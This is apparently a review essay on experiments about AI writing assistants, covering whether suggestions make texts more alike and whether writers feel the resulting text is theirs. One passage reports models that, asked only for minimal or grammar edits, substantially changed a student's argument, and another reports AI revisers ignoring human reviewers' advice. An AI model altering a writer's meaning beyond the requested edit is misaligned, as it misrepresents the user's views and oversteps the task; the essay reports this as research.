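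People could also pick up a topic from a suggestion they disliked. One participant was so annoyed by the assistant's optimism that they began arguing against its points, expressing their own opinion in their own words but on a subject that came from the model's suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Most participants still said they felt in control, because they could always reject or change the text.

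Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale by reanalysing 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, in which 462 people wrote alone and the rest had an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. People with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% faster. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a task that took about four minutes. The researchers estimate that ordinary pauses account for about 72 of those seconds, leaving nearly 40 for reading and judging suggestions.

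The people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Because the assistants were assigned at random in the original experiment, these differences are good evidence that the suggestions changed the content of the posts. But both these differences and the fourfold increase in the odds of covering a topic after seeing a suggestion about it were measured on text that included the inserted suggestions. In the words people typed themselves, the odds increased by a factor of only 1.65, which would raise a topic's frequency from 20% of the typed texts to about 29%.

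Even that increase may not be entirely due to the suggestions, since the model tends to suggest topics the writer is already heading towards. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. A better test, which they did not report separately, would compare only the words that people in the critical and positive groups typed themselves. If the critical group typed more about addiction, the assistant would be the likely reason, since people were randomly assigned to the groups.

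This evidence is compatible with the unchanged phrases that Padmakumar and He found, since people can take up a suggested topic and discuss it in their own words. But it counts against the broader conclusion that suggestions don't affect people's arguments. The strongest evidence that AI influences writers' ideas is still Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where the stories became more alike even though writers couldn't paste the model's text.

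AI suggestions probably influence writers less in ordinary writing software than they did in the experiment with posts about social media. The assistant in that experiment was deliberately one-sided and interrupted people who had barely started to think. In the essay experiment, writers saw suggestions only when they asked for them, and the models were not told to take a side. A novelist who has planned a chapter and asks for help with one sentence has less reason to change direction than someone with no plan, who is more like the people in the interviews.

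### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

A model can also make one group's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the US, and randomly assigned them to write with or without autocomplete from GPT-4o, a feedback-tuned model newer than InstructGPT. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, none of them a story. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks off.

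Whenever a writer paused briefly, up to ten words of suggested text appeared in grey, and pressing the Tab key inserted them. Participants saw about 46 suggestions per text and accepted fewer than six, but the accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'.

The researchers paired each Indian participant's text with every American participant's text on the same topic. The pairs' average embedding similarity was 0.48 when neither writer had used AI and 0.54 when both had. Texts by people from the same country were also more alike when the writers had used AI, but the increase was smaller.

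The significance test treats the 6,960 pairs as independent, although they come from only 118 people, so it overstates the certainty of the result. The increase across countries is about 0.44 standard deviations, which is large enough to take seriously. But the claim that Indian writing moved towards American writing, and not the other way round, depends on a much smaller difference. When only the Indian participants used AI, their texts became 0.22 standard deviations more similar to texts that Americans had written alone, compared with an increase of 0.12 in the reverse case. Agarwal and colleagues don't test whether these two increases are reliably different. A cautious reading is that both groups moved towards the model's style, which was probably closer to the American one.

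In another test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a text's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written alone and 83.5% for texts written with AI. For the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could identify the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it, barely above the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". Typical suggestions for the email included "finds you well", so much of the drop may come from people in both countries inserting the same polite phrases.

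The texts show differences that a similarity score can miss. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lights and sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". A participant writing without AI explained that they made their biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and ate it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while one writing with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Almost anybody could have written the AI-assisted versions. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and two people can describe the same dish differently even without AI.

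The autocomplete may also have changed what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. None of the 24 Indian participants writing alone chose sushi, but 3 of the 36 with AI did. If the AI had no effect, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three people who chose sushi were in the AI group. The share choosing Christmas was nearly the same in both groups, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

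Unlike Padmakumar and He, they measured similarity only in the finished texts, without separating inserted words from typed ones. About half of the Indian participants' text came from GPT-4o, so the inserted words might explain the whole shift. It makes little difference to a reader whether a Diwali essay is vague because the writer inserted vague phrases or started thinking vaguely. It matters more to the writer, who in the first case could get the details back by switching off the autocomplete.

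### Why feedback-tuned models make similar suggestions

In the usual form of feedback training, human judgements become a numerical reward for each possible answer, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward / *β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Take the invented example of the pig who "built a little" hut with a probability of 60%, a shed with 30% and a spaceship with 10%. Suppose that judges slightly prefer the hut, so that the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and *β* is 0.5. After training, the model writes "hut" 83% of the time, "shed" 15% and "spaceship" 2%.

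Each judge looked at one or two answers at a time and preferred the sensible one. None of them wanted less variety, but the training doesn't penalize giving the same sensible answer to thousands of people, so the popular answer crowds out the rest.

This can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before the model learns from any preferences. Fortier and colleagues tested four models after each stage of training by asking 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. After the first stage, in which the model only learns to follow instructions, the 50 answers to most questions already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7. Later stages increased the similarity only modestly.

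To find out what the first stage does, the researchers trained a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about topics other than the ones they would test. The model then favoured one comparison for most of the test topics, although none of these comparisons had appeared in the training examples. The researchers repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not learn food metaphors, such as time being a sandwich, from one example, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn it.

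On this account, tuning mostly strengthens preferences the model already has. That fits the finding that base GPT-3, which continued essays rather than answering as an assistant, had little effect on them. However, Fortier and colleagues ran these training experiments on a fairly small model.

### Whether another company's model would help

If different models made different suggestions, writers could avoid similar suggestions by using different models. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, tested this with three standard creativity tests. The figures here are from their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). They compared 102 people with seven models from seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows the average distance in meaning between the answers of two people or two models, so lower numbers mean more similar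 answers.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Each model's answers were about as original as a person's, but two models from different companies gave much more similar answers than two people did. Answers from five models in Meta's Llama family were no more alike than those from the unrelated models (0.441 versus 0.445 on the uses test), so switching companies seems to add hardly any variety.

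Part of the gap between models and people comes from the way models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word uses, which leave no room for phrasing, the average distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap half as large but still substantial. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance on the full answers from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of people's 0.738. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish, according to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026). Wenger attributes the similarity to companies training their models on roughly the same text from the internet. The tests covered only tuned commercial models, so they can't show how much the tuning contributed.

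The models may be getting more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) gave the uses test to models released over three years. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the oldest to below 0.40 among the newest. On a broader set of open-ended questions, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

Other evidence suggests that the strongest claims about similarity between AI models' outputs are overstated. A 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) describes a similar test with newer models and twelve topics, in which every topic produced more than two clusters. Two clusters is therefore not a general limit, though this doesn't show that the models are as varied as people.

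All these tests give every model the same short prompt, but a co-writing model also receives what the writer has already written. Two writers on page ten of very different novels will get different suggestions, however similar their assistants are. The tests are therefore most relevant to the start of a text, when the model has little text to distinguish one writer from another.

### The missing experiment with stories

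Apparently no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 offers people sentence continuations for their stories and compares the results with stories by an unassisted group. The closest recent experiments offered other kinds of help. Jo and Raghavan gave writers an open-ended chat assistant, Wan and Kalman offered plot ideas, and Li and colleagues had people and AI agents work on separate stages of a story. Clark and colleagues did compare machine-assisted stories with stories written alone in 2018, but their model was far weaker than current ones, and they studied quality, not whether the stories became more alike.

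The essay results may underestimate the effect on stories. A topic constrains a story less than an essay, so story writers have more variety to lose. Tuned models also often repeat the same details in fiction, such as the lighthouses and characters named Elias that Hamilton and Mimno counted. In CoAuthor, people accepted suggestions more readily for stories than for essays, and many used them to advance the plot.

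The effect could also be smaller in stories than in essays. Many of the phrases that InstructGPT repeated in the essays came from the question, and a story has no question to restate. A story's own characters and places also constrain the next suggestion, so the model is less likely to suggest a common setting, such as a lighthouse, once the writer has described a different one.

The timing of suggestions might therefore matter more in stories than in essays. A suggestion for the second sentence could decide where the story takes place, while one for the fiftieth could only change what happens there. An experiment could test this by giving some writers suggestions from the start and others only from halfway through, with a third group writing alone. Researchers could run it with CoAuthor's editor and story prompts.

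## Experiments with open-ended assistants, different rewards and divided roles

Jo and Raghavan gave 100 story writers access to GPT-5 mini and let them ask it for anything. Although all of them had just outlined a story of their own, 91% requested at least one complete draft. Of the 357 messages they sent, about 38% asked the assistant to edit something, 30% asked for a full story, and 14% asked for an opinion or some other help with the plot. In a second experiment, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of them had the assistant, and 83% of that half asked it for a complete draft.

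The story drafts had a lot in common. Many opened with "I woke up in", or had the narrator give a name and then briefly describe their own character. Few people submitted a draft unchanged. The assistant saved story writers little time, as those who had it spent 18.6 minutes writing on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for those without it.

### How much of the drafts' similarity remained

Averaged over the embedding models, the assistant's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. A fairer measure is the share of the drafts' extra similarity, compared with unassisted writing, that remained in the submitted texts. The table gives this share for six of the seven embedding models, omitting the one on which the story drafts were hardly more alike than unassisted stories.

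| Embedding model | Stories, originality bonus | Stories, technical bonus | Pitches, originality bonus | Pitches, technical bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 20% | 32% | 19% | 68% |
| MPNet | 19% | 32% | 15% | 62% |
| Qwen3 | −9% | 29% | 19% | 62% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 17% | 22% | 18% | 49% |
| Style-Embedding (style) | −7% | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| STAR (style) | 21% | 25% | 27% | 43% |

A negative share means the assisted stories were slightly less alike than the unassisted ones. The story figures are uncertain by at least 17 percentage points in either direction, and one of them by 53. Even so, it seems clear that story writers removed most of the similarity by rewriting the drafts themselves or sending the assistant more specific requests.

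Bonuses for originality did not remove all of the added similarity among assisted texts. When story writers expected a bonus for technical quality, the assisted stories were reliably more alike than the unassisted ones on six of the seven embedding models. When they expected a bonus for originality, this was true on three. For pitches, the counts were six and four, respectively.

At the end, measures that compare only wording, such as Rouge-L, no longer distinguished assisted stories from unassisted ones. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people had changed the phrasing while the deeper structure and style stayed similar. That is plausible, but embeddings combine plot and style, so embedding scores can't show which of the two stayed similar.

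### Bonuses for originality

Among people with the assistant, those paid a bonus for originality wrote clearly more varied pitches than those paid a bonus for technical quality, as measured by six of the seven embedding models. For stories, the difference went the same way on five models but was not statistically significant at the 5% level on any of them. The story experiment may have missed a real effect because it had only 50 people per group, compared with 100 in the pitch experiment. Stories also leave more room than camera pitches for people to differ without trying.

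Unassisted writers also responded to the originality bonus when writing pitches, though less consistently, which affects estimates of how much of the AI's influence the bonus cancelled. On the four general-purpose embedding models, Jo and Raghavan estimate that it offset between 66% and 79% of the homogenisation they saw under the technical bonus. On the two models built to capture style, the estimates were only 8% and 28%, with very wide margins of error. The originality bonus made assisted pitches more varied in style, but it did nearly the same for unassisted pitches, so the gap between them hardly closed.

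The two groups also got different instructions, not just different bonuses. The originality group was told to imagine a competition in which only the most original entries would win a bonus, and to find their voice. The technical group was told to imagine an assignment or a company brief. Everyone in it could earn the bonus by meeting the standard, and they were told that originality would not count. For the pitches, that standard included giving the product information, such as the camera's 5× optical zoom and two-hour battery, which makes pitches more alike. Without a group that got neutral instructions, we can't tell how much the originality bonus made the writing more varied and how much the technical bonus made it more alike. Nor can we tell whether the money mattered, since asking people to be original might have worked just as well without a bonus.

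People who wanted to be original kept using the assistant. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50% longer writing their requests than the technical group did, with no matching gain in variety. In the pitch experiment, they put hardly any extra effort into requests, yet their pitches were much more varied, so most of the gain probably came from their own editing. Texts written for originality scored slightly lower on organisation and technique. But messier writing doesn't fully explain the extra variety, because when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same technical score, the originality group's were still more varied at every score from 5 to the maximum of 8.

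### People who kept the assistant's words and people who didn't

Most story writers kept either a large part of the assistant's text or very little of it, which the averages don't show. Those who kept little still sent it almost three messages each and were more likely than the others to ask for a full draft. They read it and then mostly wrote their own story. One of them, a novelist, objected strongly to using AI in creative writing. The people who kept a lot had more experience of writing with AI (1.84 against 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4), so experience did not seem to make people better at getting something distinctive out of it.

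Jo and Raghavan report that people who kept little of the draft (light users) generally wrote stories as varied as unassisted ones, and that the homogenisation came from those who kept a lot (heavy users). Among writers with the technical bonus, this difference was clear only on a model built to capture style, where light users' stories were 0.017 more alike than unassisted ones and heavy users' were 0.112 more alike. On a general-purpose embedding model, the increases were 0.059 and 0.065. Light users may have kept their own style but still picked up some content from the draft they had read, as Doshi and Hauser's writers did from plot ideas they could not paste. However, each subgroup had only about 25 people, and with the originality bonus the light users' increase was much smaller on both measures (0.025 on the general-purpose model and 0.004 on the style model).

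These people chose how much of the AI's text to keep, so the comparison can't show what effect keeping it had. Someone with a conventional idea for a story, for example, may find the assistant's version acceptable and keep it. This problem is worse in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, then classed 28 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users.

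On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the unassisted essays, while the light users' essays were scattered among the unassisted ones. Heavy users also took a neutral position 69% more often than people without AI. The researchers conclude that such essays fail to express what people think. But people with no firm view on money and happiness have less to say, and so more reason to let a model write the essay, and they might have written something neutral anyway. Only the comparison between all 55 people with access to AI and the 45 who wrote alone was randomized.

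The same paper has a second study that avoids this difficulty, again with essays. Before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three models and compared the revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, even when told to make only minimal edits or correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

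Every draft went through both kinds of revision, so differences between lazy and diligent writers can't explain the result. But no student saw the models' versions or could reject changes. Writers who check each edit would probably keep more of their meaning, so the study shows how the models revise drafts rather than how co-written essays turn out.

### One person in a chain of AI agents

Almost all the experiments so far start with a human writer and add a model, but Li and colleagues did the reverse. Software can now write a story by passing it between several AI agents that each do a different job, such as planning or drafting. If people are to remain involved, someone has to decide which part of the work to give them.

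In this experiment every story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, and then a second review and revision. Each contributor saw the prompt and the work handed on from the stage before. In the all-human chains a different person did each stage. In the all-AI chains GPT-4 Turbo did every stage, with no memory from one to the next. In the four mixed arrangements people took one role and GPT-4 Turbo took the rest. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories, counting each chain's draft and two revisions as separate stories. Each arrangement had between 23 and 29 chains, spread over four prompts.

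Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, 5.10 to 4.35 out of 7, but the all-AI stories were also far more alike. Two all-AI chains given the same prompt both produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. One all-human chain on that prompt began with a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the plan. The next person reinterpreted the scene as the first moments of an AI waking up, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Another human chain was about scientists who fear such an awakening.

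The table shows how diverse the final stories were when people took one role. The last column gives the approximate share of the diversity gap between all-AI and all-human chains that people closed by taking that role.

| Work done by people | Diversity | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0% |
| Both reviews | 0.21 | 7% |
| Draft | 0.28 | 26% |
| Plan | 0.36 | 49% |
| Both revisions | 0.40 | 62% |
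| Everything | 0.53 | 100% |

Human reviewing did almost nothing for diversity, because the AI revisers mostly ignored the advice. Human drafting helped surprisingly little, given that people wrote the entire first version. Human drafts were about as varied as those GPT-4 Turbo wrote from human plans, but two rounds of AI revision then reduced diversity by 0.076 for the human drafts and by 0.04 for the drafts based on human plans. The AI agents mostly reworded the text, which removed much of the wording in a human draft but left the events in a human plan largely intact.

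Li and colleagues recommend having people write the plan, arguing that this raises diversity while keeping creativity at the AI's level. I find the claim about diversity convincing, although diversity was only partly restored, with about half the gap remaining. The evidence on creativity is weaker. Ratings for stories with a human plan did not differ reliably from those for either all-AI or all-human stories. With so few chains in each arrangement and four ratings per story, only a large difference would have shown up.

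The evidence for planning over revising is also weak. Stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity of the mixed arrangements (4.54), which Li and colleagues describe as a drawback of human revision. But after they corrected for multiple comparisons, those stories were not reliably worse than the all-AI stories or any others. The diversity comparison isn't quite even either, because two people worked on each story in the revision arrangement and only one in the planning arrangement.

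To show how the choice depends on what one wants, Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and combined them:

value = *u* × diversity + (1 − *u*) × creativity

Having people review was best when *u*, the weight on diversity, was below about 0.2. Planning was best between 0.2 and 0.5, and revising was best above that. Someone who cares equally about both is therefore almost exactly on the border between planning and revising.

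### Student writers and the early stages of a story

An earlier experiment supports having people keep the planning. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of working. Some could only write prompts and then accept ChatGPT's output or ask for a new version, without adding their own ideas. Others came up with the idea and outline alone, then had ChatGPT draft and edit the story under the same restriction. The rest could share every stage with ChatGPT as they liked.

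| | Average similarity to the rest of the group |
|---|---|
| Written alone | 0.647 |
| Student supplies idea and outline, AI writes | 0.710 |
| Shared throughout | 0.743 |
| Student only accepts or rejects | 0.779 |

Supplying the idea and outline removed roughly half of the extra similarity that appeared when students could only accept or reject (0.069 out of 0.132). That is close to the half that a human plan recovered in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, kinds of writer and similarity scores, so the match is partly luck, but it is reassuring that the effects were of similar size despite these differences.

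The students who could only accept or reject also wrote the lowest-rated stories. Four raters scored each story on a seven-point scale, and this group's stories scored about a third of a point lower than those of either other group. The restriction hurt the better writers most, while weaker writers improved under all three arrangements. Students who could only accept or reject were also less satisfied, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story."

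Working alone, the students mostly wrote young adult fiction, which often drew on their own lives. With ChatGPT they wrote more fantasy, crime and science fiction, especially when it also chose the idea. Each student may have moved further from their usual genres, but they moved towards similar ones. When students supplied the idea, their mix of genres was no more uniform than in the unassisted stories, but their stories were still more alike in meaning than the unassisted ones.

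The students were randomly assigned to the three arrangements, so the differences between those arrangements are good evidence of their effects. The comparison with writing alone is weaker because everyone wrote alone first. By the second day the students had practised, and some had presumably already told the personal story they most wanted to tell. These changes could have made the later stories more or less alike even without AI.

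### What this implies for sentence suggestions

Writers who use sentence suggestions normally choose what the story is about, and they can change or delete anything they have accepted. They do the planning and the final revision, the two jobs that added the most variety in the chain experiment, and the model does part of the drafting. Stories written with sentence suggestions should therefore be less alike than stories whose plots an assistant invents. Jo and Raghavan's story writers also outlined first and edited last, and their finished stories kept between none and a third of the drafts' extra similarity.

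This reasoning works less well for people who don't plan, because an early suggestion can become their plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed order of stages leaves out people who discover a story sentence by sentence, which they think may be how most people write. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, metaphors became more alike when suggestions came before people had their own idea, so early suggestions may make unplanned stories more alike too.

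The people in the chains also worked on strangers' stories, one stage each. Someone revising a story she planned herself knows what it was meant to be, and may undo more of the model's changes than a stranger would. The experiment added one person to a process otherwise carried out by AI, the reverse of co-writing. Li and colleagues did not include an arrangement closer to usual co-writing, with people planning, reviewing and revising while an AI agent only drafted.

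### Networks of people and models

One experiment appears to contradict the finding that AI makes stories more alike. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues compared three networks of contributors, one with only people, one with only GPT-4o and one with both. Each network was a grid of 25 positions and ran for 25 rounds. In each round, a new contributor at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every network started from the same few sentences about a man named John who can't find his front door key until he hears his cat playing with it inside.

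Averaged over all rounds, the AI-only stories were the most diverse, scoring 0.88 against 0.86 for the mixed network and 0.82 for people alone. Readers also rated the AI-only stories the most creative, at 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.33 for the mixed network and 2.48 for people alone. Over time, the AI-only network lost diversity while the mixed network gained it and ended up more diverse than the AI-only one.

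Shiiku and colleagues' results contradict Li and colleagues' largely because the two studies used different tasks and measures. Shiiku and colleagues scored diversity by how many words the stories shared, giving more weight to rarer words. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, so their stories shared those words to the end. GPT-4o dropped them almost immediately and wrote about dreams and the cosmos. By this measure, a hundred human stories about John's keys look repetitive even if their plots differ. Li and colleagues gave people a prompt rather than a finished story to elaborate, and compared the meaning of whole texts.

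The claim that mixing people and models leads to the most diversity is also less certain than it appears. The human-only network needed 25 × 25 = 625 contributions and had 625 participants, so there was apparently only one network of each kind. Because each story descends from its neighbours' stories, one popular early version can shape everything that follows, and a second mixed network might have ended differently. Shiiku and colleagues also describe the mixed network as half people, but 254 participants out of 625 contributions is about 41%. Their results are evidence about how stories change as they pass between people and models, but no one in the experiment wrote a story of their own with help.

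### One assistant or two

Dividing the work between two assistants might also keep texts varied. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people had five minutes to write each of two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, on topics from a newspaper's series for students. The creative essay is closer to a story, but it isn't clearly fiction. Some people wrote alone, some had one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) that commented on the essay in at most 50 words at a time, and some had both assistants in different roles. For the creative essay, one assistant commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure and craft.

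Kumar and colleagues used a language model to list each essay's main points and measured how similar the points were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). The assistants were supposed to comment on the writing rather than write it, so the ideas of people with one assistant became more similar even though they had little or no suggested text to insert.

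Whether two assistants are better than one is less certain. Essays written with two assistants were about as varied as those written alone, but the difference in variety between the one-assistant and two-assistant groups could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Another language model rated the essays in both groups higher for quality than unassisted ones, and the difference in quality between the two groups could also be due to chance. More people in the group with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused. One participant was distracted by comments appearing from one assistant and then the other.

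Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people, but only 247 passed the attention check and wrote two essays of at least 40 words. If having two assistants made people more likely to give up, the remaining writers in that group would not be comparable with those in the other groups.

Even if the benefit is real, the design can't show its cause, because the group with two assistants got a second company's model, two specialised roles and a second set of comments all at once. The second company's model is an unlikely explanation, because Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies give very similar answers on creativity tests. The specialised roles seem more promising, and a single model could play both. To test this, one group could get two assistants with the same general role and another could get one assistant that alternates between the two specialised roles.

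## Experiments on whether writers feel the text is theirs

Researchers have to ask writers whether they feel a story is theirs, whereas software can score how similar two stories are. People nearly always report less ownership of text they wrote with a model than of text they wrote alone. The size of the drop depends on how the model helped, and its cause is still unclear.

### How researchers measure ownership

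Joshi and Vogel measured ownership with four questions adapted from earlier research on student and group writing, and *Who Owns the Text?* used the same four. One is "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?" The others concern how responsible people feel for the text, how personally connected they feel to it, and how emotionally connected. People answer each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average is their ownership score.

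Answers to the four questions tend to rise and fall together. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. The average is therefore fairly free of noise, but it could still reflect a general liking for the task rather than ownership. People's enjoyment of the task did not follow the same pattern, which is some evidence against that explanation.

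Other researchers rely on a single question. Draxler and colleagues asked "To whom should this text belong" and had people answer on a slider from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). This measures who people think ought to own the text, which may differ from whose they feel it is. The slider also trades one party's ownership against the other's, so someone who thinks a bland greeting belongs to nobody has to choose the middle, as does someone who thinks it fully belongs to both.

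Pierce and colleagues argue that the feeling of ownership comes from controlling a thing, investing oneself in it and knowing it intimately, as a novelist may know long stretches of her manuscript by heart. Their theory doesn't establish which of the three matters most when a writer accepts a suggestion. The experiments provide much more evidence about control and effort than about intimate knowledge, which has little time to develop in a ten-minute session.

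### Short stories from longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel recruited 41 people and analysed the answers of 32, after excluding those who had padded their text with dummy words, apparently pasted it in, or had technical problems. Each person produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, in random order, about three given nouns such as "apple", "doctor" and "house". They wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the other three. The three prompts had to be 3 words, 50 to 100 words, and 150 to 200 words long.

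| | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 1.96 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 6.31 |
| Words the person wrote | 3 | 68 | 161 | 172 |
| Minutes spent | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 3.44 | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| Similarity of the person's text to the story (0 to 100) | 3 | 36 | 46 | 100 |

Most of the three-word prompts just repeated the nouns, so their writers contributed nothing of their own. The score of 1.96 for three-word prompts is probably close to what people would give a stranger's story. Prompts of 50 to 100 words closed 46% of the gap between that score and the score for writing alone, and prompts of 150 to 200 words closed 62%.

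The longer prompts worked at least partly because people put a plot in them. In one, a girl keeps asking her grandmother for a dog and finally gets one for Christmas. Of the 64 longer prompts, 27 consisted entirely of plot and only 4 entirely of instructions. On average, people rated the stories they had written alone lower in quality than the model's, although the differences could be due to chance. Even so, 12 of the 32 ranked the story they had written alone as their favourite.

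Ownership stopped recovering in a second experiment, in which 34 new people had to write prompts of 150 to 200, 175 to 200, or 200 to 250 words. It averaged 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54, compared with 6.19 for writing alone. The similarity between prompt and story, measured by how many single-character changes would turn one into the other, stayed at about 47 out of 100 in all three cases. Even when people wrote more words than the finished story contained, the model reworded most of what they wrote. One of them complained that "it's just washing away your work".

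In both experiments people could press the button only once, and they could not edit the result, reject it or ask for another. This is closer to requesting a story than to co-writing one. Writers who can restore a favourite sentence afterwards might feel more ownership than these scores suggest.

### Suggested phrases, sentences and paragraphs

When writers can choose among suggestions, how the software inserts the text matters. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write birthday emails and short stories about a holiday on their phones. Each person wrote without AI, with a list of three suggested phrases to choose from, and with GPT-2 adding one word per second until they stopped it. The table gives the median for authorship and averages per text for the other measures.

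| | Alone | List of phrases | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like the author (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Key presses | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Presses of the delete key | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Characters in the final text | 260 | 340 | 338 |

People pressed twice as many keys with continuous text as with the list, but felt less like the author. Much of the extra work was deletion. Excluding deletions, they typed nearly the same amount in both, with about 131 key presses for the list and 153 for continuous text. They probably felt less like the author with continuous text because they had to remove phrases they had never agreed to, whereas with the list they judged a phrase before it entered their text. Twelve of the 18 complained about a lack of control over the continuous text. People were also less satisfied with those texts, which may partly explain why they felt less like the author.

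*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) tested longer suggestions, on argumentative essays instead of stories. The study recruited 131 people through a university health system. Each wrote one essay alone, one with sentences suggested by GPT-3 and one with suggested paragraphs. Participants shared their screens on video calls, so secret use of ChatGPT is unlikely to have affected the results. On a seven-point scale, human raters scored the essays written with paragraph suggestions 0.18 points higher than the unassisted ones, and those written with sentence suggestions 0.29 points lower. Writers reported a moderate loss of ownership and satisfaction when they had suggestions. Sentence suggestions therefore seem not to have been worthwhile, since they weakened ownership without improving the essays.

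Two features of this experiment may have exaggerated the loss of ownership. First, the ownership question began by telling people that they had collaborated with an AI, which invites them to give it some of the credit. If Dhillon and colleagues used the same words after the unassisted essay, they were telling people something false. Second, in two of the three task orders, which covered 94 of the 131 people, the unassisted essay came straight after the one with suggested paragraphs. An essay may feel especially like one's own just after a model has offered to write whole paragraphs of another. Dhillon and colleagues adjusted for whether an essay came first, second or third, but this doesn't remove the effect of what came just before it.

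### Suggestions in the writer's own style

If suggested text feels foreign because it sounds like somebody else, a model that imitates the writer might do less to weaken the sense of ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* describes a test of this with 176 people and GPT-4o, which again did not involve stories. Everyone wrote a business email alone, a proposal for a new product feature with suggested sentences, and a cover letter with suggested sentences from "Emma", whom the software presented as a writing coach. About half of the participants first supplied a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o summarised its style in five points, and the software added these to every request for a suggestion.

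The imitation could be rather literal. One person's sample was a story about the joys of gardening, and the suggestions for their cover letter compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". Writers without a sample got phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

On the seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Presenting the model as a coach therefore made little difference. People who had supplied a sample scored 0.43 points higher on average, but this average includes the email, for which nobody had suggestions, so the results for each task are more informative.

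| Drop in ownership compared with the email | Without style matching | With style matching | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1.15 | 0.91 | 21% |
| Cover letter | 1.23 | 0.47 | 62% |

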